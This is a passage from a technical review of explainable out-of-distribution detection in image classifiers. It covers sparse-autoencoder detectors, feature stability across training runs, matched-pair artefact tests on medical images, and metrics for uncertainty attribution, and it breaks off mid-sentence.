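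The calculation also relies on activations rebuilt from concepts, and Kumar and Ahuja argue that simplifying such a reconstruction for human readers makes it less faithful. Roberts and colleagues do not report how closely the uncertainty from their rebuilt activations matches the original uncertainty. If the factorization leaves out a feature that makes the classifier uncertain, the method cannot attribute the resulting uncertainty to any concept. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may miss fine, pixel-level sources of uncertainty, partly because they used a single patch size.

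Neither experiment can distinguish the causes of uncertainty from features that merely accompany it. A snow concept would help reject wolves even if the classifier ignored snow. Similarly, knowing that photographs are blurred is enough to discard them, whether or not the blur caused the uncertainty. This may be another reason concept amounts did better than importances, besides the weak response of highly uncertain images.

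The second experiment could have supplied some of the missing evidence, because the researchers had the original photographs and added the distortions themselves. For each dog, the distortion's effect is the difference in uncertainty between the clean and distorted versions. If the noise concepts had high local importance mainly where that difference was large, the case for treating them as causes would be much stronger.

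## Sparse autoencoder features as reasons for an alarm

Roberts and colleagues described their images with 90 concepts, which they learned from the same batch they wanted to explain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of thousands of features in advance, then rewrites the representation of any new image as a combination of relatively few of them. Researchers had mostly used SAEs to study language models, but in 2026 several groups used them to build OOD detectors for images, hoping that the features that triggered an alarm would also explain it.

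### How a sparse autoencoder works

Like a VAE, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder, but it works on a network's internal representation instead of the image, and its code is usually longer than its input. For a representation $h$ of $n$ numbers, the encoder produces activations $s_1(h), \dots, s_m(h)$, one for each of $m$ features. None of them is negative, and most are zero. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, and the decoder rebuilds the representation as

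$$\hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i(h)\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i(h) .$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second charges for every unit of activation, so training favours codes with few active features.

Suppose a two-number representation has three features available: fur (1, 0), water (0, 1) and snow (0.6, 0.8). The representation (3, 4) is exactly 3 units of fur plus 4 of water, but it is also exactly 5 units of snow. The penalty is $7\gamma$ for the first code and $5\gamma$ for the second, so the loss is lower for the snow code, whether or not the photograph shows snow.

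The penalty also shrinks the activations. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the loss is lowest at 4.9 units of snow, because lowering the activation from 5 to 4.9 adds 0.01 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.02 off the penalty. A top-k SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations, but it gives a plain image as many features as a crowded one.

### CAPS: adding the concepts of the predicted class

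Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, use an SAE to detect unfamiliar medical images. Their classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and gather information about the whole picture in one extra vector, the class token. The method, Class-conditioned Activation Perturbations (CAPS), assumes that a familiar image already has the features typical of its class, so adding more of them should change little. It has four steps:

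1. Train an SAE on the class tokens of the training images.
2. For each class, find the 20 features with the highest average activation, add up their directions and scale the sum to length 1. The result is the class's concept vector $v$.
3. For a new image, look up the concept vector of the predicted class and add $\beta v$ to the final-layer representation, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the push.
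4. Measure how far the logit of the predicted class moves, and flag the image if the shift exceeds a threshold that 95% of held-out ID images stay below.

The same push raises the logit by different amounts for different images, because the network normalises the representation before computing the logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the representation's $n$ numbers and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives every representation the same length. If the representation already points along the concept vector, the push only makes it longer, and normalisation undoes the change. If it points elsewhere, the push turns it towards the concept and the logit rises.

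For a small push, Chhetri and colleagues derive the shift

$$\Delta \ell \approx \frac{\beta}{\sigma}\left[\, w^\top v - \frac{(w^\top \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top v)}{n} - \frac{\big((h-\mu)^\top v\big)\big(w^\top (h-\mu)\big)}{n\sigma^2} \right],$$

where $w$ holds the classifier's weights for the class and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. The formula becomes much simpler if $w$ and $v$ are the same vector, with length 1 and mean 0. The first term in the brackets is then 1 and the second is 0. The centred representation $h - \mu$ has length $\sigma\sqrt n$, so its inner product with the concept vector is $\sigma\sqrt n \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The third term is therefore $\cos^2\theta$, and

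$$\Delta \ell \approx \frac{\beta}{\sigma}\,(1 - \cos^2\theta) .$$

The shift is $0.19\,\beta/\sigma$ for a well-aligned image with a cosine of 0.9 and $0.91\,\beta/\sigma$, almost five times as large, for a poorly aligned image with a cosine of 0.3.

But the score also depends on the spread, $\sigma$. At the same angle, doubling $\sigma$ halves the score, so an alarm can reflect a small spread as well as missing concepts. In this simple case, the logit before the push is $\sqrt n \cos\theta$, so the score depends only on the logit and the spread, and the classifier's own weights could provide everything the SAE does. In a real network, concept vectors differ from class weights, so the SAE may well add something. Repeating the experiment with the class weights, or a random direction, in place of the concept vector would test this directly, but Chhetri and colleagues report neither control.

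### Results on medical images

The researchers tested CAPS on three kinds of medical image, each time holding back some classes as OOD:

- For endoscopy, the classifier learned three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract from 2,400 images, and five other classes were OOD.
- For retinal scans, it learned normal eyes and one disease from 63,520 images, and two other conditions were OOD.
- For histopathology, which examines tissue under a microscope, it had 75,237 training images, and two kinds of cancer-related tissue were OOD.

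The table gives AUROC, followed by FPR95. ViM and NECO are existing detectors that use the geometry of the latent space.

| Method | Endoscopy | Retinal scans | Histopathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 0.796 / 55% | 0.937 / 25% | 0.953 / 23% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.841 / 41% | 0.902 / 28% | 0.935 / 26% |
| ViM | 0.826 / 41% | 0.898 / 29% | 0.936 / 26% |
| NECO | 0.600 / 72% | 0.848 / 36% | 0.947 / 24% |
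| Energy | 0.636 / 68% | 0.838 / 38% | 0.934 / 24% |
| MSP | 0.510 / 97% | 0.518 / 96% | 0.922 / 32% |

CAPS did clearly better than the other methods on retinal scans and very slightly better on histopathology, but the Mahalanobis distance did better on endoscopy. NERO, an earlier explainable detector from some of the same researchers, compares how relevant each neuron was to the prediction. It scored between 0.744 and 0.768.

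Chhetri and colleagues blame the endoscopy result on the small training set of 800 images per class, which they had tried to compensate for by pretraining the endoscopy SAE on a much larger endoscopy collection. The endoscopy results also changed noticeably with the number of concepts and the strength of the push, while results for the other two datasets were mostly stable. This is a limitation for medicine, where a hospital may have few labelled images.

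To test whether the features meant anything, the researchers showed a blinded clinician groups of images that strongly activated the same feature. Each group came with an OOD image that barely activated the feature but that the classifier had confidently put in the same class. The clinician named what the groups had in common, such as the opening of the appendix or bile staining, and picked out the OOD image because it lacked what the others shared.

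The review supports the names, but it involved one person, and Chhetri and colleagues describe its outcome in words, without a success rate. They also chose the outliers for their low activation, so the review can't show how often OOD images lack the features of their predicted class. It left out the harder cases, in which an OOD image activates those features strongly.

### SAID: comparing sparse codes at several layers

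Ayush Karmacharya, Luke Luschwitz and colleagues introduced a second detector, SAID, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It leaves the representation alone and compares codes instead. The researchers trained a top-k SAE on each of four layers of an ImageNet classifier and stored the average code of every class at every layer. For a new image with code $z_l$ at layer $l$, and average code $\mu_l$ for the predicted class, the score is

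$$S = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{l} \frac{z_l^\top \mu_l}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_l\rVert} .$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the image's code and the class's average code, and a low average of these terms raises the alarm. Suppose the average code for "plant pot" at one layer is (4, 3, 0) for leaves, terracotta and feathers. An image with the code (0, 3, 4) has a cosine of 9/25, or 0.36. An image with the code (2, 1.5, 0) has a cosine of 1, even though its features are half as strong as the average, because the cosine depends only on their proportions.

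On a vision transformer, SAID detected semantic shift with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the next best method, the Mahalanobis distance.

| OOD images | SAID | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (categories close to ImageNet's) | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| NINCO | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.964 | 0.972 |
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 0.929 | 0.924 |
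| Textures | 0.953 | 0.925 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.986 | 0.947 |
| FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 0.982 | 0.950 |
| COVID (medical images) | 0.981 | 0.961 |

On the first four datasets, which look most like ImageNet, SAID averaged 0.873 and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.870. Almost all of SAID's advantage therefore came from the datasets of surfaces, digits, clothes and medical images. These look nothing like the photographs the classifier was trained on, so they are where a user least needs an explanation.

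On ResNet-50, SAID averaged 0.896 and ViM averaged 0.893, but ViM had a slightly better FPR95 (29.3% compared with 30.5%). SAID did poorly on SSB-Hard here, with an AUROC of 0.643 compared with 0.725 for the best method.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested covariate shift with three altered versions of ImageNet. One adds artificial corruptions, one varies the lighting and camera settings, and one consists of drawings and other artistic renditions. SAID had the best average on both networks, again with a smaller lead on ResNet-50.

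### What the earlier layers add

Most detectors use only the end of the network, where a well-trained classifier has discarded details that don't affect the class. Karmacharya and colleagues found that corrupted images mostly overlapped with clean ones in the last layer of the vision transformer. In two earlier layers, the corrupted images were easier to separate from clean ones and formed clusters by type of corruption. Adding the earlier layers raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset.

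The best layer for detection depended on the kind of shift. Textures and corrupted images were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO and the artistic renditions were easiest to detect in the last. The layer with the lowest score could therefore give a rough diagnosis, with an early layer suggesting image damage and a late layer suggesting unfamiliar content. The renditions are an exception, because they are a covariate shift but were detected best in the last layer.

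At least part of the benefit comes from the extra layers rather than the SAE. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest training images, gained more from the extra layers than SAID did, with or without SAE codes. SAID still had better final scores, and it stores only one average code per class and layer instead of a large set of training images.

Settings that improve detection can also make the codes harder to read. The vision transformer's SAEs had 2,048 features each, with 128 active in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. Detection improved with more active features and levelled off only beyond 448. A code with 384 of 2,048 features active is still sparse, but that is too many to read as a list of reasons.

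### How GPT-5.5 named the features

Choi and colleagues needed a person to name the concepts behind an existing detector. Karmacharya and colleagues had thousands of features at four layers, so they used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to describe them. For each feature, they showed GPT-5.5 a grid of the training images that activated it most, with the activation strengths. They included worked examples in the prompt, such as "spiders on a spider web", and asked for one sentence about what the feature responded to.

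A feature name based on familiar images may not fit unfamiliar ones, as when a "dolphin skin" feature might respond to wet rubber. Naming a feature from only the images that activate it most strongly adds to the risk, because a feature named "white dogs" may also respond weakly to white carpets.

GPT-5.5 then saw new images, each with the names of its most active features, and marked each name true or false. The researchers compared 200 familiar images from 40 classes with 200 semantic-shift images and 200 covariate-shift images. They calculated concept agreement (the share of names that GPT-5.5 marked true) and layer agreement (the share of layers at which it marked at least one of the top three names true). Concept agreement was lower for both kinds of OOD image than for familiar images, and the gap was wider in the later layers.

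GPT-5.5, the judge, had instructions to reject a name only if it clearly didn't describe the image, so a vague name such as "grid or mesh-like patterns" could pass more easily than "giant pandas". Features in later layers tended to have names for higher-level content, and such names probably fit fewer unfamiliar images. Part of the wider gap could therefore come from the kind of name. GPT-5.5 also wrote the names it judged, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges.

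The agreement test counts every rejected name as a mismatch, but a name can be rejected for two different reasons. Suppose an unfamiliar black-and-white animal activates the feature named "giant pandas". The network may represent the animal as a kind of panda, in which case the name accurately describes the network's error and a faithful explanation should include it. Or the feature may respond to any black-and-white pattern, in which case GPT-5.5 chose too narrow a name.

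### From a score to a reason

Neither detector's score shows why an image triggered an alarm. CAPS adds 20 concepts together before it measures anything, so its score can't show which of them the image lacked. SAID computes its score from every feature in the code without using the features' names. Its agreement test happens afterwards, so changing every name wouldn't affect the alarms. The examples in the SAID paper show names drawn from the three most active features at a layer, which are less than 1% of the active features in the later layers and may not be the ones that lowered the score.

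Both scores could be split by concept after they are computed. For a small push, the CAPS shift is the sum of the shifts from each concept. Suppose a class has two concepts at right angles, and their combined direction matches the class weights. An image's representation has a cosine of 0.8 with the first concept and 0.1 with the second. Its cosine with the combined direction is then about 0.64, and the shift is $0.595\,\beta/\sigma$. The first concept contributes $0.14\,\beta/\sigma$ and the second $0.455\,\beta/\sigma$, so about three quarters of the alarm comes from the second concept, which is nearly absent.

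For SAID, if $a$ and $b$ are the image's code and the class average, each scaled to length 1, the distance of the cosine from a perfect match is

$$1 - a^\top b = \tfrac12 \sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2 .$$

In the plant pot example, the scaled codes are (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). The shortfall of 0.64 splits into 0.32 for the missing leaves, 0 for the terracotta and 0.32 for the unexpected feathers. Unlike a list of the three most active features, these shares add up to the quantity that triggered the alarm.

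Even these shares would need careful interpretation, because a missing feature is often normal. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compared the active features of images of the same class in a vision transformer. Two such images shared only about 9% of the features active in at least one of them. If each image had 50 active features, they would have about 8 in common. An ordinary photograph of a plant pot therefore lacks most of the features active in another. The share for "missing leaves" would be meaningful only if it were unusually large compared with its share in familiar images.

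Unfamiliar images may also have all the expected features. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examined OOD images that a vision transformer labelled "plant pot". These images activated the main features of that class and hardly activated those of an unrelated class, rosehip. But the activations were weaker and more evenly spread than in real plant pots. The paper's detector uses this difference by comparing the proportions of a class's main features with their usual proportions. Its alarm might mean that leaves and terracotta were both present but in an unusual ratio, which is accurate but not much help to a user.

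Shin and Kim separate detection from explanation completely. Their method, PLUS, takes the 16 most active SAE features of the predicted class and measures how unusual the representation is within the space they span. Adding PLUS to 18 existing detectors on seven networks improved the AUROC for OOD images similar to ImageNet in all 126 combinations. For MSP on a vision transformer, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.781. Using 16 randomly chosen SAE features instead gave almost no improvement.

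But the PLUS score depends only on the space that the 16 directions span. Any other set of axes for the same space would give the same distance, just as the rotated axes of a VAE gave the same images. Shin and Kim accordingly do not claim that people can interpret the features. Their results show that SAE features can improve detection without supplying reasons, so a high AUROC for CAPS or SAID is not evidence that its explanations are right.

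### Whether a second training run finds the same features

Like the VAEs that Locatello and colleagues trained, SAEs can differ between random seeds, so the reasons for an alarm may differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported this problem in language models. Only 30% of the features in one 131,000-feature SAE also appeared in a run with another seed. Top-k SAEs, the kind SAID uses, depended more on the seed than those trained with an activation penalty.

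Vision models have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs several times on DINOv2, a large vision model, and paired the features of different runs so that their directions matched as closely as possible. The average cosine between paired features was 0.542 for top-k SAEs and 0.710 for SAEs with an activation penalty, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. Two variants of non-negative matrix factorization, the family of methods that Roberts and colleagues used, reached 0.925 and 0.933. However, their reconstructions were much poorer, capturing 55% to 67% of the variation in the representations, compared with 90% for the top-k SAE.

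An average of 0.54 could mean that half the features recur exactly or that every feature recurs roughly. Two features can also point in the same direction but respond to different images. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared how features affect the network's final output. Li removed a feature from the network's representations, measured the change in the output, and repeated this with the matching feature from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

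| Vision model and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 of 12 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 of 12 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 of 12 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

When Li shuffled the pairs, none passed, so the matches were far better than chance. But 208 of 512 pairs failed even among the closest matches at layer 6, where the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine above 0.7.

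Li's formula for the change at the layer itself explains how this can happen. The relative error is $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine between two features' directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across images, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. Two features with the same direction and strength but an activation cosine of 0.8 have an error of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.25, so they are not interchangeable.

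The number of features active at a time may also affect their stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after the longest training, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. If SAID's SAEs behave the same way, the features from later layers, where 384 are active at a time, would be the least reproducible, and these features have the most class-specific names. This is only a guess, because stability also depends on the network, the data and the size of the dictionary. Neither the CAPS paper nor the SAID paper reports comparing features across training runs.

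Features can be meaningful even if they are unstable across training runs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found SAE features semantically meaningful across a range of image tasks. Two runs could each give a sensible but different description of the same photograph. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable features often reflect a subspace that recurs across runs, although each run divides it differently. A detector that uses the whole subspace could then raise the same alarms after retraining but give different features as the reasons.

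### Proposed remedies

The archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues requires each feature direction to be close to a weighted average of representations typical of the real data. On DINOv2, this constraint raised the average cosine similarity of feature directions across training runs from 0.542 to 0.927, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this improvement to the starting point, because every archetypal run began training with the same dictionary. On DINOv2 representations of rabbits, the distance between two runs after training, where 0 means identical, was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with different random starts and 0.243 for archetypal SAEs. It was only 0.068 for ordinary SAEs that shared the archetypal starting point.

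Archetypal SAEs trained on a language model from different random starts converged more slowly than ordinary SAEs. The vision test covered only one class of images and one group of settings, so the archetypal restriction may help elsewhere. However, two runs with the same starting point can agree even if the data don't determine which features are right.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, locate part of the problem in the encoder, which has to guess all the activations in a single pass. In the earlier example, multiplying (3, 4) by the three directions gives 3 for fur, 4 for water and 5 for snow, although 5 units of snow are enough on their own. A trained encoder does better than this, but it can still choose poor activations, and the dictionary then learns from them. Their method, ConSDL, does the following for each representation:

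1. Search for the non-negative activations that best balance reconstruction against the activation penalty.
2. Adjust the sizes of the active features again without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
3. Update the directions, with an extra penalty if two features that are active together point in nearly the same direction.

On artificial data with known features, ConSDL recovered almost all of them, even in settings where ordinary SAEs failed. On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% above the average of six kinds of SAE but only 1.9% above the best. For agreement between activations, the gain over the best SAE was larger, at 13.3%. On CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 features recurred across runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7,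 compared with about 4,000 for a standard SAE.

ConSDL's features were also often more specific than those of a standard SAE. For example, the standard SAE had one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several, including features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. This detail could make an explanation more precise, but it would also give users more features to read.

A stability score can be misleading. Adding the penalty on similar features cut the near-duplicates in the CLIP dictionary from 5,564 to one, but lowered its stability from 0.85 to 0.78. ConSDL also takes more computation than an ordinary SAE because it runs a search for every representation. Choi, Lim and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models and did not use it for OOD detection.

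A team that already has an SAE could keep it and show users only the features that recur across training runs. The most direct way to find them is to train several SAEs and apply Li's removal test. Predicting stability from a single run takes less compute, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports doing this with an AUROC of 0.869.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, so dropping the others should have little effect on either for ordinary inputs. They also found that most of the unstable features rarely become active. A stability filter might therefore remove the feature that best describes what is strange about an OOD image.

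## Testing whether the named cause is the real one

A feature can recur in every training run and have a name that fits the image without causing an alarm. SAID's agreement test and the clinician review by Chhetri and colleagues checked whether names matched what the images showed. CLUE's test with an artificial data source checked whether a change removed real ambiguity. To find out whether a named cause triggered an alarm, researchers need images with a known cause and need to see what happens to the alarm when they remove that cause.

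### Matched pairs and comparison edits

A good test uses three versions of the same image:

- The original contains exactly one known cause of novelty, such as a ruler next to a mole.
- The matched version is the same photograph without the ruler.
- The comparison version keeps the ruler but has an edit of similar size somewhere else, such as on plain skin.

If the ruler caused the alarm, the alarm should fade only in the matched version. The comparison version is needed because editing leaves traces, such as smoothed edges, that can change a detector's score on their own. The invented scores below are for three detectors that raise an alarm when the score is above 10.

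| Detector | Original | Ruler removed | Plain skin edited | Likely reason for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7 | 13.5 | The ruler |
| B | 14 | 7 | 7.5 | Unclear, because any edit lowers the score |
| C | 14 | 13 | 13.5 | Something other than the ruler |

Removing the ruler lowers detector A's score by 7, and the comparison edit lowers it by 0.5, so the ruler accounts for about 6.5. For detector B, the same subtraction leaves only 0.5.

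The explanation should follow the same pattern. If it attributes 6 points of detector A's score to "ruler", that amount should fall to almost zero in the matched version and stay near 6 in the comparison version. "Ruler" is the wrong explanation for detector C, even if the photograph clearly shows one.

The test works best when the alarm has a single cause. If the photograph also contained ink, and either object was enough to trigger the alarm, removing only the ruler would not stop the alarm, even though the detector reacts to rulers.

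### Rulers and annotations in medical images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) made matched pairs from real medical images in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They searched two public datasets and found 250 skin photographs with a ruler and 228 breast ultrasound images with annotations. Neither artefact helps with the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on 90% of the images without artefacts (1,403 skin photographs and 552 ultrasound images) and kept the other 10% as familiar test images.

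In each of the 478 images with an artefact, the researchers outlined the artefact and covered it by hand with pixels from the same image, smoothing the edges. They decided against a generative model because it might have introduced another unfamiliar feature or changed the correct diagnosis.

They then compared 16 detectors. Twelve were confidence-based, meaning they use the classifier's output layer, as MSP and energy do. The other four were feature-based, meaning they use earlier layers, as the Mahalanobis distance does here. The table gives AUROC for one of the two networks, a ResNet18, averaged over five training runs. "Artefact" is the score for telling images with an artefact from familiar ones, and "error" is the score for telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

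| Detector | Skin, artefact | Skin, error | Ultrasound, artefact | Ultrasound, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
| DICE (confidence-based, tuned on OOD images) | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.709 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.539 |

MSP and energy detected rulers no better than chance. The Mahalanobis detectors found artefacts much more often, but on ultrasound images they barely distinguished wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

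The matched pairs help explain the difference, because the network diagnosed some images confidently only when the artefact was present. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that an artefact can resemble an intensity pattern that the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis. They also cite a proof that networks of this common type can make highly confident predictions on images far from their training data.

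Some of these diagnoses were correct, but only because of the artefact. When the researchers kept only predictions with a high MSP, these cases made up a larger share of the remaining predictions on artefact images. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed more of the artefact images but could lower the accuracy of the remaining predictions. Using both filters gave the most trustworthy predictions but also rejected more images.

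The right explanation for an alarm depends on the detector. A maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector flags an image when its largest class probability is low, so a ruler that increases this probability can't be the reason for the alarm, even if it is the only unfamiliar object in the photograph. A concept method that names the ruler for every detector describes the photograph but doesn't explain the alarm.

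Anthony and Kamnitsas used their pairs to study changes in the diagnosis. They did not report how removing the artefact changed each detector's score, and they made no comparison edits. But they published the outlines and the cleaned images, so another team could measure the score changes, make comparison edits, and test concept explanations on the images.

### The same artefact in another colour

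*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, a follow-up involving the same two researchers, changed one property of an artefact instead of removing it. The researchers recoloured the colour charts in skin photographs but kept the charts' texture. Reddish charts became black, and charts in other colours took on the average colour of a skin lesion.

Most of the 40 detectors found an artefact more easily when its colour resembled the lesion's. In the original photographs of charts and ink, AUROC for dissimilar colours was on average 7.1 percentage points lower with feature-based detectors and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based ones. The recoloured charts showed the same tendency, so other differences between the photographs are unlikely to explain it.

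The researchers also changed the training data. In chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, a Mahalanobis detector was better at finding bright squares than dark ones, with an AUROC about 6% lower at the dark end. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, the pattern reversed, and AUROC was about 4% lower at the bright end. This is unusually direct evidence that the features the network learns affect which squares the detector finds most easily.

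"Ink" would thus be an incomplete explanation for an alarm that red ink triggers and black ink often does not. The researchers trace part of the effect to colour changes, which tend to lie along latent-space directions in which ordinary training images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to these directions. Removing five colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap between colours. A vocabulary with a single concept for ink of any colour could not express this dependence on colour.

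### Five properties of an uncertainty attribution

Matched pairs take a lot of work, so researchers often grade explanations with scores calculated from the model. Emily Schiller and colleagues compared several of these scores in *No single metric tells the whole story*. They ran each network many times with Monte Carlo dropout or a close variant, and used an existing method to divide each prediction among the input features. A feature's share of the uncertainty was the variance of its contribution across the runs.

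They tested this approach on MNIST digits and on a table of wines with 11 measurements each, using metrics for five properties:

- **Correctness.** Feature flipping replaces the features with the largest shares, one after another, and tracks the uncertainty. A low score is better because it means that the uncertainty falls quickly.
- **Consistency.** Repeatability is the similarity between explanations of the same input from different random seeds.
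- **Continuity.** The stability score alters the input slightly, keeps the alterations that leave the uncertainty about the same, and finds the largest relative change in the explanation for the size of the alteration. Lower is better.
- **Compactness.** Complexity is the entropy of the shares, which is low when a few features have most of the uncertainty.
- **Conveyance.** This property, which the paper introduces, is how reliably uncertainty from a known source reaches the right feature's share.

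One of the two conveyance metrics is close to a test with a known cause. The researchers set a single wine measurement to four standard deviations above its average, which should make it a leading source of uncertainty. If its rank among the features changes from $r$ to $r'$, the relative rank improvement is

$$\frac{r - r'}{r} .$$

A move from eighth place to second scores 0.75, but a move from second to eighth scores −3. Because of this asymmetry, random rankings of 11 features would average about −0.65 rather than 0.

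The other conveyance metric compares the shares with a formula for how randomness from dropout should spread through the network to the explanation. The table, which omits this metric, gives results for the wine data with Monte Carlo dropout.

| Metric | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Repeatability of the shares, by cosine | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
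| Repeatability of the ranking | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Stability score (lower is better) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |

Schiller and colleagues included SHAP and LIME partly as a check on the metrics. Both rely on random sampling, which breaks an assumption behind the variance method, so a good metric should give them poor scores. Most metrics did, but SHAP had the best stability score, and feature flipping scores differed only slightly between methods.

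SHAP's complexity score of 2.38 suggests why. The maximum for 11 features is $\ln 11$, or 2.40, so SHAP divided the uncertainty almost equally among them. Nearly equal shares have a high cosine similarity even when their order is random, and they can change only slightly when the input changes. An explanation with almost no information can therefore look both repeatable and stable.

The results for digits were harder to interpret. Every method gave almost perfectly repeatable rankings, but after the researchers inverted the colours of 25 random patches, every relative rank improvement was negative, between −0.14 and −0.44. They could not tell whether the explanations or the metric caused the negative scores.

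### Why the scores disagree

For most metrics, attribution methods differed in which inputs they explained well, and the rank correlation between methods was usually below 0.5. For feature flipping, it was 0.82 on the wine data but only 0.04 on MNIST. Schiller and colleagues consider these differences partly natural, since methods that work differently may capture different aspects of a model.

The two conveyance metrics were also nearly uncorrelated on the wine data, with correlations of no more than 0.11 in either direction. Rank improvement compares the explanation with a person's expectation that an extreme measurement should cause uncertainty, while the formula compares it with the network's own mechanism. If a network doesn't use alcohol content, an explanation that attributes none of the uncertainty to an extreme alcohol reading is accurate. It would score badly on rank improvement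 but could score well on the formula.

Another weakness of feature flipping is that replacing features can push an input outside the training distribution and create new uncertainty. The scores above 1 in the table may be a sign of this, if 1 represents the original uncertainty. A comparison edit would also help here, by showing how much uncertainty comes from replacing features with low importance in the explanation.

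Some disagreement between tests would remain even with perfect measurements. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of its examples are sufficiency, which keeps only the named features, and comprehensiveness, which removes them.

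Suppose a photograph contains a ruler, ink and slight blur. The ruler or the ink alone would add 10 to the alarm score, but both together also add only 10. The blur adds 2, so the total is 12.

| Explanation | Score with only this cause | Score without this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 10 | 12 |
| Blur | 2 | 10 |

The ruler is the better explanation by sufficiency because it produces most of the score alone. Blur is better by comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score by 2, while removing the ruler does nothing. Both tests are valid. Someone who wants to know what sets off the detector needs the first answer, while someone who can correct only one fault in the photograph needs the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of test, which seems right. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to use unless it is clear from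 the paper which question the score is meant to answer.

### Moving the metrics from pixels to concepts

Schiller and colleagues attributed uncertainty to pixels and measurements. Some of their metrics would work unchanged for concepts, and others would need to be adapted.

| Metric | Use with concepts |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | Works for a fixed set of concepts, but after retraining someone has to match the new concepts to the old ones |
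| Complexity | Works for any set of shares, but the maximum depends on the number of concepts |
| Stability | Needs a new formula for sparse codes, because it divides by each original share and most of these are zero |
| Feature flipping | Needs a definition of removing a concept |
| Relative rank improvement | Needs images in which only one named property changes |
| Conveyance formula | Needs a new derivation for explanations that don't use the variance across runs |

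The most important choice in a removal test is how to remove the concept. Subtracting the concept's direction from the network's representation tests whether the detector uses that direction. Editing the property out of the picture also tests whether the direction has the right name. If subtracting the "ruler" direction stops an alarm but erasing the ruler from the photograph does not, the direction contributes to the alarm but may respond to something else, such as dark hairs. If the name is right, both changes should stop the alarm.

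The ruler photographs could be used to measure rank improvement, since the change between the cleaned and original versions is known. If "ruler" ranks 12th among the concepts in the cleaned photograph and third in the original, the improvement is (12 − 3) / 12 = 0.75. A comparison edit should leave the rank of "ruler" roughly unchanged.

### Sorting flagged images by type

A search for the unfamiliar concept makes no sense if an image is merely ambiguous. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) address this in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Their method sorts flagged images by looking at what lies near them in the classifier's latent space. For a set of images $\mathcal{D}$, the density around a new image $x$ is

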